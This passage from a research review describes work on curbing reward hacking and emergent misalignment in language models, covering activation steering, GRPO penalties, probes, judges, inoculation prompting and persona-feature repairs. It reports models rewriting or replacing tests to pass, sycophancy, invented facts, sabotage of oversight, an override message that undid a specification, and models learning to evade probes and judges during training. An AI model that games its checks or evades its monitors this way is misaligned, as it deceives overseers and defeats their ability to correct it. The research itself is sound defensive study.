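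Without steering, the model gamed 42% of these requests (90% interval 38–47%). Adding the hacking direction from the coding tasks at a strength of −24, three times the strongest setting in the coding experiment, lowered this to 28% (24–32%). The original optimised vector lowered it to 23%, but the share of answers that were empty, cut off or repetitive rose from 4% to 11%.

The best result required a new vector. The original honest sentences talk about submitting code, which doesn't apply to an essay, so Meek and colleagues trained another vector with sentences that only reject hacking. At strength 24, it lowered gaming to 12% (10–16%) and left 6% of the answers degenerate. At strength 28, gaming fell to 6%, but 11% of the answers were degenerate. This shows some transfer, since the hacking sentences still came from coding, but a developer would need examples from each new domain to find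 suitable settings. The results also don't measure the quality of the remaining answers, so they would miss answers that were complete but worse.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the thresholds Lu and colleagues had calibrated on English did not carry over to other languages. A fixed threshold may therefore do nothing in one language and interfere constantly in another.

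A last experiment suggests that the hacking direction partly represents deceit in general. Meek and colleagues steered the model while it wrote short stories in which someone faces an awkward question, such as whether a broken stereo was working before it was posted. Without steering, the characters lied in about 33% of 120 stories. Strong steering towards hacking raised this to 56%, and equally strong steering away lowered it to 27%. This link to deceit may help the edit transfer to new kinds of cheating, but it could also interfere with legitimate requests, such as writing a convincing liar.

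### Detecting a hack before it happens

Goodfire has also worked on detecting reward hacking from a model's activations. In September 2026, its researchers Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues published *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations during LLM Evaluations*. They too steered a model towards hacking while it wrote stories, in their case about someone taking a test. The stories with awkward questions follow this design. Detection matters to Meek and colleagues because a cap combines a detector with an edit, so it can only be as selective as the detector.

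The right moment to intervene may differ between models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three small models on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, then estimated at each token how likely the model was to be hacking. In Llama the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A cap applied at every token can handle both patterns, but a check at one fixed point might miss the hack.

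A detector's accuracy also depends on whether it learns from attempted hacks or only from successful ones. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has tried to cheat without gaining anything. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 coding transcripts from Qwen3-8B and trained detectors with both kinds of label. A detector's score was how often it ranked a cheating transcript above an honest one for the same problem, so guessing would score 0.5. When the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful hacks scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts. Those trained on attempts scored at least 0.96, and the best, which also used the finished files, reached 0.997 across all the test problems. The detectors can also supply a penalty during reinforcement learning, but the model may then learn to evade them.

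A coding agent can have a hacking rate of zero without always behaving as intended. With the hacking direction capped at −12, no run counted as a hack, but only 75% ended in an honest submission. In some of the other runs, the agent may never have submitted anything. Some may also contain failed attempts to cheat, if only programs that pass the tests count as hacks, as in ImpossibleBench.

### Is a written instruction enough?

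The specification alone reduced hacking to one run in 60, so the test can't show that any of the steering methods suppresses hacking better. The optimised vector led to more honest submissions, 92% at strength 16 compared with 78% for the specification. But Meek and colleagues trained that vector on sentences about submitting honestly, so it may mainly make the agent more likely to submit. A prompt is much easier to use, because steering requires access to the model's activations.

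Zhong and colleagues had already found that a prompt's wording can matter a great deal. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a looser prompt, but on only 1% when told to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. With the same instruction, OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33%. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving agents an explicit way to stop and ask for human help worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Meek and colleagues tested coding only on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, where prompts may work unusually well.

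Meek and colleagues expect prompts to weaken over long runs. One reason is context rot, in which a model uses its instructions less well as its context grows. On this they cite *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a paper on unstable safety behaviour in agents with long contexts. Another reason is compaction, in which an agent running out of context space replaces its history with a summary that may omit some of its instructions. They add that an agent working in a group may receive contradictory instructions from other agents.

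Independent evidence also shows that rules can be lost in compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four frontier models on long tasks and found that, on average, about one of three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents keep and follow such side constraints. A developer can often avoid this failure by reinserting the specification after every summary.

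Meek and colleagues' own specification still worked in runs of up to 120 turns, which is some evidence that it lasts that long, but they did not test whether it weakens over time. They also tried adding a sentence to the user's first message stating that the agent's only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule against this did not apply. This undid most of the specification's effect, even though one of its nine principles is to treat such instructions as void. They did not give the steered agents the same message, so it is unclear whether steering would have kept more of its effect.

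It may well have, since a user's message can't switch off a cap. But the message could still change the activations in other ways, because the cap limits only one direction at one layer. The evidence comes from a single model and a few dozen labelled transcripts, and the vectors for the coding tests came from the same kind of corrupted task as those tests. For now, steering looks most useful as a second safeguard for developers who control the model and can't trust every instruction it receives.

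## Penalising reward hacking inside reinforcement learning

Steering a coding agent prevents cheating only while the steering is applied, and the model keeps any tendency to cheat that it learned in training. A developer who controls the training can give cheating a low reward so that reinforcement learning doesn't strengthen it. This requires detecting the cheating, because a test that the model has disabled still reports a pass. Detectors that read the model's activations can help, unless the model learns to evade them.

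### How models learn to rewrite their tests

Studying this requires a training task with a loophole that models find on their own. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking published by Wong, Engels and Nanda in December 2025, provides one. The small open model Qwen3-4B solves programming problems from LeetCode. It is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution, but not that it can define its own run_tests(), which then replaces the real one. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a safeguard, cheating became the dominant behaviour after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained model cheated on 79% of new problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

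The training algorithm in these experiments is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, here 16, and each attempt receives a reward r. Its advantage is

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 15 attempts fail and one passes by replacing the tests, the cheating attempt gets a large positive advantage, and there is no honest solution to reinforce.

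Advantage modification, a method from April 2026, derives a penalty for cheating from the model's activations. In initial training runs on a very similar task, two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, both went through three phases. At first they rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests contained real test cases that their own solutions couldn't pass. Then they went back to solving problems honestly for a while. Later they cheated in a simpler way, by writing a test function that printed a success message and checked nothing.

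Models seem more likely to return to cheating when honest attempts rarely earn reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, though Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Cheating also returned sooner when the developers let fewer correct attempts count in each update.

### A penalty that reverses the reward

The penalty uses a "shortcut" direction built from 80 pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a support worker whose employer counts closed tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The direction d is the average difference in activations between the two sentences in a pair, computed from 60 of the pairs, and it ranked the remaining 20 correctly. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated did too, but during training the shortcut score followed the rate of cheating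 much more closely than the other two scores did.

Each attempt gets a score s = h·d, where h is an activation from the model's middle-to-late layers. The developers standardise this score within the group:

z = (s − group average) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

They tried two penalties, both of which apply only when z is above 0:

additive: r′ = r − α·z

multiplicative: r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z))

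Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is more than one half when z is positive. At the developers' setting of α = 2, the multiplicative version, which they call a discount, therefore makes a positive reward negative for every attempt with an above-average score. For example, a successful hack earns 3.5. With z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73 and the new reward is 3.5 × (1 − 1.46), or about −1.6.

This reversal probably explains why the method works. Suppose a group contains one hack with z = 1 and three honest failures. Each failure earns 0.5 because its code runs, and each has a score no higher than average.

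| Penalty | Reward of the hack | Reward of each honest failure | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | +1.73 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.73 |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | +1.73 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.6 | 0.5 | −1.73 |

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so reducing the hack's reward in this group has no effect as long as it remains the highest. The penalty must push it below the reward for an honest failure. The results fit this account. With the multiplicative penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated on 84.0% of problems at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and stronger settings brought little further improvement.

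The published description places the score at the last token of the prompt, which can't be correct as written. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that token are the same for every attempt at a problem, whatever it writes afterwards. Every z would be 0 and the penalty would never apply. Elsewhere the description refers to a separate score for each attempt, and its charts show higher scores for hacking attempts than for honest ones. The developers therefore probably took the score from the attempt itself, but the training settings in the appendix don't specify where.

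The next table gives the percentage of problems on which each trained model cheated when it could, and the percentage it solved when it couldn't cheat. HumanEval is a separate programming test. "Suppression" means capping the activations along d at zero while the model writes its training attempts.

| Training | Phi: cheated | Phi: LeetCode | Phi: HumanEval | Llama: cheated | Llama: LeetCode | Llama: HumanEval |
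|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |
| Loophole, suppression | 72.3 | 6.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 3.0 | 44.5 |
| Loophole, additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 58.9 | 47.8 | 3.0 | 43.2 |
| Loophole, multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 |
| No loophole, no penalty | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 |

The multiplicative penalty prevented most of the cheating and recovered most of the programming ability that cheating had cost. It also cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. The developers think suppression was less effective because it acts only while the model writes, so the weight updates can bypass the blocked direction.

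When there was no loophole, the penalty did no visible harm. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the LeetCode problems after training with the penalty and 15.2% after training without it. This is a little surprising, because the penalty also reverses the reward for a correct, honest solution if its shortcut score is above average. Perhaps correct solutions tend to have low shortcut scores. The figures are given without any spread across repeated runs. The main comparison also leaves out penalties based on ordinary probes and judge models, so it doesn't show that the shortcut direction is a better detector than they are.

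### Penalties from probes and judges

*Steering RL Training* tests such detectors, with three training runs per setting. In some runs, the researchers gave flagged attempts a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. In others, they left flagged attempts out of the update, which is called screening. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

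Screening let some cheating through even with a perfect detector because it removed bad examples without discouraging cheating. The detector flagged only attempts whose code failed the real tests. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and the model began replacing tests more often.

Imperfect detectors gave mixed results. A linear probe that was only 80% accurate during training prevented cheating in all three runs when used as a penalty. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy and random errors failed to prevent it in one of three runs. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught roughly 85–95% of hacks during training, but only about half of the responses it flagged were hacks. Using it as a penalty gave some protection, though the model learned less programming. When it was used for screening, two of three runs ended in cheating.

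Three runs were too few to support firm conclusions. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the work with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Most runs with a probe or judge penalty still ended in cheating. The new probe was trained on other tasks, whereas the earlier one was trained on examples of this hack, which probably explains much of the difference. A probe trained on outputs from three unprotected runs of the same task again suppressed the cheating.

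The reward scheme helps explain how good a detector must be. A solution that passes the tests earns 3, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged attempt loses 3. Let a be the accuracy of a detector whose errors are random, and s the share of problems the model can solve honestly. The expected rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, these come to 0.80 and 1.25, so honest work gets more reward. The two are equal when a = 1 − s/2. For honest work to get more reward, the detector's accuracy must exceed 90% if the model solves 20% of its problems, but only 75% if it solves half.

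Easier problems therefore reduce cheating even without other protections, much as in the experiments with Phi-4-mini. The untrained model solves 20% of the standard problems, and all of Wong and colleagues' unprotected runs on them ended in cheating. It solves 49% of an easier set, on which only 60% of the unprotected runs ended in cheating, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average.

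Real detectors did worse than the formula suggests. Simulated detectors that made random errors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, matched or beat real detectors that were at least as accurate. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn to exploit the kinds of mistake a real detector makes repeatedly. A high score on a fixed set of examples is therefore poor evidence that a detector will still work during training.

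Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to sycophancy. In a medical chat task, a patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. Without a detector, the model learned to agree with patients too much. A simple probe penalty didn't help. The researchers then used easier questions, made the detector more sensitive, and screened flagged answers instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unprotected training, to the level of a model trained without the bias in its reward, and agreement with the physician fell by only 1.2 points. Similar changes with a stronger judge cut sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing accuracy. Because half of the patients' suggestions are correct, a model that simply learned to contradict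 them would have lost accuracy. Many tests of sycophancy would not detect that failure.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the prompt rather than the reward. During training, the developer uses a system prompt to request the unwanted behaviour or declare it acceptable, then removes the prompt before deployment. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat only when told to. Preventative steering applies the same idea with a vector instead of a prompt.

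Suppose training raises the probability of a cheating answer to 90%. If the model cheats 1% of the time before training, its log-odds of cheating must rise by 6.8. If the inoculation prompt already makes it cheat 60% of the time, they must rise by only 1.8. The model may keep only this smaller change once the prompt is removed.

*Steering RL Training* found modest and inconsistent benefits from prompts that stated that the only goal was to pass the tests, invited the model to look for loopholes as part of an audit, or described the loophole outright. Some of the resulting models rarely cheated without the prompt, while others cheated almost every time. A prompt that combined the goal of passing the tests with a description of the loophole gave the best protection but also reduced programming ability the most.

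Earlier work had found that inoculation prompting reduces reward hacking when a model learns from example answers, where the prompt only explains cheating that is already in the data. Reinforcement learning may be a harder case because the model writes its own attempts under the prompt, so the prompt also leads it to cheat more, and training can then strengthen that cheating.

Anthropic used inoculation prompting for a different purpose in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learns to cheat on tests can become misaligned in other ways, and the technique reduced this spread in a larger model. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic did not examine how much the model had learned to cheat without the prompt, or whether it had lost ability. *Steering RL Training* did not test for wider misalignment, so the two sets of results are compatible.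 Inoculation prompting may be better at limiting the consequences of cheating than at preventing it.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Researchers know to look for reward hacking, but Goodfire wants to find unwanted lessons that nobody anticipated and keep the model from learning them. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this approach intentional design and describes its aim as controlling what a model learns from each training example.

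The essay's example is a set of texts that solve maths problems in the style of a pirate. Training on them teaches both maths and pirate-speak. To separate the two, one uses a sparse autoencoder, with its labelled features, to break down the gradient, the change that training is about to make. For each feature, let a be its activation at a token, d its direction and g the gradient of the activations at that token. Its share in the lesson is

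average over tokens of a · (d·g)

In the pirate texts, this picks out maths and pirate features, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the maths and reject the rest. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate-speak and the model learns another way to produce it.

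In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), who all work at or with Goodfire, turned the idea into a procedure for preference data. They use autoencoder features to find concepts that are significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. A person then marks the concepts the model should not learn. The procedure found several problems in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and models trained on Dolci were easier to trick into harmful answers than before preference training.

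One way to block a marked concept is to subtract its contribution from the reward:

r′ = r − λ·s

where s is a score for how strongly the answer expresses the concept, such as a feature's activation or the output of a probe, and λ sets the strength. In the formula given earlier for ideal preference training, the model's answers are reweighted by exp(β·r). Suppose β is 1 and the reward pays 0.7 extra for flattery. Since e^0.7 is about 2, training doubles the odds of a flattering answer over an equally good plain one. If λ·s is also 0.7 for flattering answers and 0 for plain ones, the odds stay where they were. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy works in the same way, but applies only where the reward favours agreement.

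Bhalla and colleagues show that inoculation prompting, steering during training and data filtering can all be seen as ways to remove the same term. Their derivation assumes the rewarded concepts are statistically independent. If the concepts aren't independent, subtracting one also removes some of another, as happens with persona vectors.

One study tested four methods on Llama-3.1-8B by planting traits in its training data, including cheerfulness, overconfidence, formality and avoidance of conflict. Rewriting the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to show a trait, and adding pairs whose preferred answer showed it for 5% of the preference prompts, was enough to teach the model each trait. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward subtraction then reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts for different traits. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for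 traits that run through a whole answer.

The test shows that the subtraction can work, but under favourable conditions. The researchers knew which trait they had planted and built a separate dataset to find its direction. A developer who starts from the automatic list of concepts must first recognise the problem. Bhalla and colleagues do report applying the full procedure to faults they found in Dolci itself, including sycophancy and weakened safeguards.

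### Does training against a detector teach evasion?

Many AI safety researchers are wary of any training that uses interpretability tools. A model trained against a detector can lower the detector's score by giving up the behaviour, or by continuing it in a form that the detector misses. In the second case, the fault remains and the detector can no longer reveal it. Some people therefore call training against such a tool "the most forbidden technique".

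Wong and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence for this worry. They distinguish two ways a model can evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model writes hacks that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the same text no longer triggers the probe. To tell the two apart, they ran the probe on each attempt's text twice, once with activations from the model in training and once with activations from the original model. A lower score for the model in training means its activations have shifted.

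Every run with a simple probe penalty showed both semantic evasion and a shift in the activations. Cheating first spread through semantic evasion, and the activations shifted after cheating had become common. By the end, the shift had lowered the probe's score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier experiments had found such shifts when the probe supplied most of the reward, or when training used the probe's gradient to adjust the weights. Here an ordinary penalty produced them, even though it gives the model no information about how the probe works.

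A run can also look successful while this happens. The probe trained on three earlier runs suppressed cheating when the researchers repeated those runs, and the activations did not shift. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those the activations shifted, which lowered the probe's score by 0.32. A developer who checked only the rate of cheating would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

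Judges that read only text have a similar weakness. When the penalty came from such a judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were more common in the hacks that the judge missed than in those it caught.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique fail, but argues that modified ones work. In its work on hallucination, the reward comes from a probe that runs on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes what the model in training has written, and its weights never change, so training can't alter the activations that a given text produces. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucination through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and, more surprisingly, that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.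 The essay gives no figures for these results, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the approach.

Using a frozen copy of the model rules out representation evasion of the probe that supplies the reward, but not semantic evasion. Wong and colleagues' model first learned to get past the probe through semantic evasion, which they measured with the original model's activations. A frozen copy would provide those same activations, so the runs would probably have failed even with one.

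Wong and colleagues' results on invented facts are also less encouraging than Goodfire's. In a third task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for including more facts, so it learned to make some up. A simple probe penalty had no effect, and an improved version lowered the rate of invention by only about 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during reinforcement learning. A stronger and more sensitive judge, together with easier prompts, cut the rate by 86 points. Unlike Goodfire, Wong and colleagues used a small model, activations that changed during training, and a reward that favoured invented detail.

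Goodfire's other principle is to avoid "fighting backprop", which means not blocking a change that the training data keep reinforcing. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering fit this principle well because they supply the unwanted trait from outside, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it, and they add no detector to the reward for the model to evade. A penalty fits less well, because as long as the underlying reward favours cheating, a hack that the detector misses keeps its full reward. The risk is probably smaller with a fixed set of preference pairs, as in Bhalla and colleagues' test, because the model doesn't write new answers during training and so can't search for ones that the detector misses.

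Wong and colleagues found that when the penalty made up more of the reward, runs ended in cheating less often, but the models' activations shifted somewhat more. With a heavy penalty that grew with the probe's score, 40% of the runs collapsed and the model gave only wrong answers that scored low on the probe. Screening caused no shift, since it never directly rewards a low score, although some models still cheated through semantic evasion. They therefore recommend using probes to screen rather than to penalise, even though penalties had prevented more cheating in the first benchmark.

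No one has run a comparable test on advantage modification. The shortcut direction hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the directions in the original and trained models. But those models were trained without the penalty, so the result doesn't show what happens when training favours moving activations away from that direction. Cheating was measured by what the code does rather than by the shortcut score, so evading the score would not explain the fall in cheating.

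Goodfire also suggests keeping some interpretability tools out of training and using them only to check the finished model. Tools used in training must take little enough compute to run on every example, while those used for the final check can be slower and more thorough. This works only if the two sets of tools miss different problems, and Goodfire concedes that most current tools rest on similar assumptions. Evidence from judges suggests that shared weaknesses are a real problem. Wong and colleagues found that training against one judge lowered its accuracy by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%.

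Another option does not require a detector of cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes penalising changes in how the model reads the prompt. A language model predicts each next word of the prompt as it reads, and the penalty keeps these predictions close to the original model's without constraining the answers. On three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and the models solved at least as many problems correctly. The method seems best suited to faults that reinforcement learning introduces, such as rewriting tests. It may help less with sycophancy, which is usually present before this stage.

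## Repairing a model that a narrow fine-tune has made broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on subjects that the training data never mention, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in January 2026, that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code.

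Broad misalignment caused by a narrow fine-tune looks like a good case for a surgical edit, because if many kinds of bad training data cause the same change inside a model, reversing that change should repair the damage from any of them. OpenAI's researchers found such a change and could suppress it, but they also repaired a model by fine-tuning it on about 120 good examples.

### Why narrow data have broad effects

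In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that insecure code is only one of many possible causes of broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

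Copies trained on wrong answers about maths, science, health or cars gave misaligned answers 56–71% of the time, compared with about 20% for the copy trained on insecure code. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning, so the misalignment does not seem to come simply from the loss of safety training. Emergent misalignment also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into complying with a harmful request. An affected model may still refuse direct harmful requests (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

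Wang and colleagues argue that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Amplifying a villainous character makes bad advice more likely, so it is an easy way for the model to fit bad training data. Villains also do many other bad things, and the model begins to do them too. A reinforcement learning experiment gave this explanation some support. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. The reward was only a number, so the model can't have copied the persona from its training examples.

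### Finding the toxic persona

To find the change inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the middle layer of the original GPT-4o before any post-training. For each feature they computed

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

over the evaluation prompts, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. An increase doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so they tested each one by adding its direction to the activations of the original, well-behaved GPT-4o. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried a range of strengths for each, choosing the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They then focused on the ten features with the strongest effects.

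The strongest was feature 10, which they call the toxic persona. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Adding it made GPT-4o give misaligned answers 57% of the time, about as often as the copies trained on bad advice did. The next three features concerned sarcasm, and adding each one produced rates of 43%, 38% and 23%, respectively.

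Subtracting the toxic persona feature from the fine-tuned copies reduced their misalignment. The researchers again chose the strongest setting that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. The misalignment score doesn't reflect those incoherent answers, because the researchers replaced each one with a new answer before grading. Staying within the 10% limit is also only weak evidence that the steered model has kept its knowledge and skills, as the earlier results on MMLU and maths showed.

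Subtracting one feature may also leave part of the fault in place. On a wider set of tests, adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. A model could therefore still give wrong advice after the toxic persona feature is subtracted.

### Restoring the assistant persona

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, looked at the features whose activity had *fallen* the most. Many concerned answering questions and giving advice. The one that had fallen furthest is most active where the assistant's reply begins, so OpenAI calls it the assistant persona. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other feature that repaired the models in this way made them less coherent.

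This result is much better than a repair that tolerates 10% incoherence. It also resembles the Assistant Axis described earlier, where Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by keeping activations from drifting too far from the assistant's usual range. The assistant features and the toxic persona don't seem to be simple opposites, though. Subtracting the features that worked best for repair often did little to misalign the original model, whereas the toxic persona could be used either to misalign a model or to repair one. OpenAI concluded that the toxic persona drives misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

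The repair may weaken the model in ways these scores don't measure. OpenAI had GPT-5 compare steered answers, and GPT-5 described them as clear, neutral and practical when the assistant feature was added, and as creative, abstract and whimsical when it was subtracted. A model constantly steered to sound like a helpful assistant might become worse at fiction or humour, but it would still score well on coherence because plain advice is coherent.

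### Do different fine-tunes share one direction?

An edit is more useful if a developer can find it in one damaged model and apply it to others. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this using the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers, with no sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained misaligned models made them more aligned. Wang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned copies of GPT-4o from the aligned ones, whatever subject they had been trained on.

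*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a replication outside OpenAI, compared features in four open models before and after fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and those for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pre-training.

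However, the damage isn't all the same, since Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the severity of misalignment varied considerably between evaluation questions. Fine-tuning had changed the activations on training and evaluation prompts in similar but not identical ways, with moderate to high overlap.

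Training on reward hacking produced a different pattern. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, it gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it was more likely to sabotage oversight and to state answers confidently when it lacked the tools to find them. Adding a feature for one character deceiving another to the original GPT-4o increased this false confidence. Adding the toxic persona feature did not, although that feature was somewhat more active in the fine-tuned model. An edit developed for bad advice might therefore miss the misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

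### Repair by short retraining

Wang and colleagues also tried a repair that required no knowledge of the model's internals. They took the copy of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and these came from a single ambiguous case. They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 batches of four would make 140. Either total is about 2% of the number of insecure examples.

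Good examples from an unrelated subject worked almost as well. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% of the answers were misaligned. But this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original GPT-4o. Training on health advice seems to have stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects without fully removing it. Even after 180 steps on secure code, some bad behaviours in a wider set of tests had not returned to their original level.

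The source of the good examples may matter too. GPT-4o had written both the secure code and the health advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, it sometimes became incoherent and mildly misaligned within 5 to 10 steps, even if the text was harmless. Having GPT-4o lightly reword the text reduced both problems. In the version of GPT-4o without safety training, harmless human-written data raised the misalignment score from 7% to as much as three times that, mostly by amplifying faults the model already had. So a developer can't assume that a little extra training on any harmless dataset will repair a model.

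Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning might not repair other kinds of misalignment. A brief fine-tune on one narrow subject had misaligned their models, so most of what the models had learned before was probably intact. A fault that developed over months of training may be much harder to reverse.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Retraining a misaligned model can also erase useful skills it learned from the first fine-tune. This didn't matter in OpenAI's test, because the first fine-tune had taught the model only to write insecure code. But a company's own data might teach a valuable skill along with a bad persona.

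Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning for this problem. Before training, they choose directions that represent unwanted concepts. During training, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions. This removal is the same operation as Hassani and colleagues' conditional edit at a strength of 1.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for a programming skill and the second for a toxic persona. The original model produces (2, 1), and ablating the persona direction during training turns this into (2, 0). If training changed the weights to produce (2, 4), the later layers would still receive (2, 0), so the model's answers and its loss would stay the same. Training on this loss therefore does not strengthen the persona here. If training changed the weights to produce (3, 1), the later layers would receive (3, 0), so the model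 can still learn the skill. When the ablation is turned off after training, the model produces (3, 1), with more skill and no more of the persona than before.

Casademunt and colleagues report that the method made misaligned answers about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the fine-tuning task. It requires no change to the training data, and the finished model runs without added steering. However, developers need to know which concepts to remove, and the method could interfere with learning if the task depends on one of them.

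Another possible weakness is that the training data still favour the unwanted persona. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o without changing any weights. The model's loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. If training can't use that direction, it may reduce the loss in a similar way through others, perhaps the sarcasm features. Goodfire described this problem with its pirate example, and it's a reason to remove several related directions at once. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting avoid the problem because they supply the trait from outside.

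Training can also penalise the broad change directly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes later work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who tried to fine-tune on narrow bad data without causing broad misalignment by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. Ordinary training seems unlikely to achieve this. When Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow task, none produced a clearly better-aligned model that fitted the training data equally well.

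### Which repairs did automated researchers choose?

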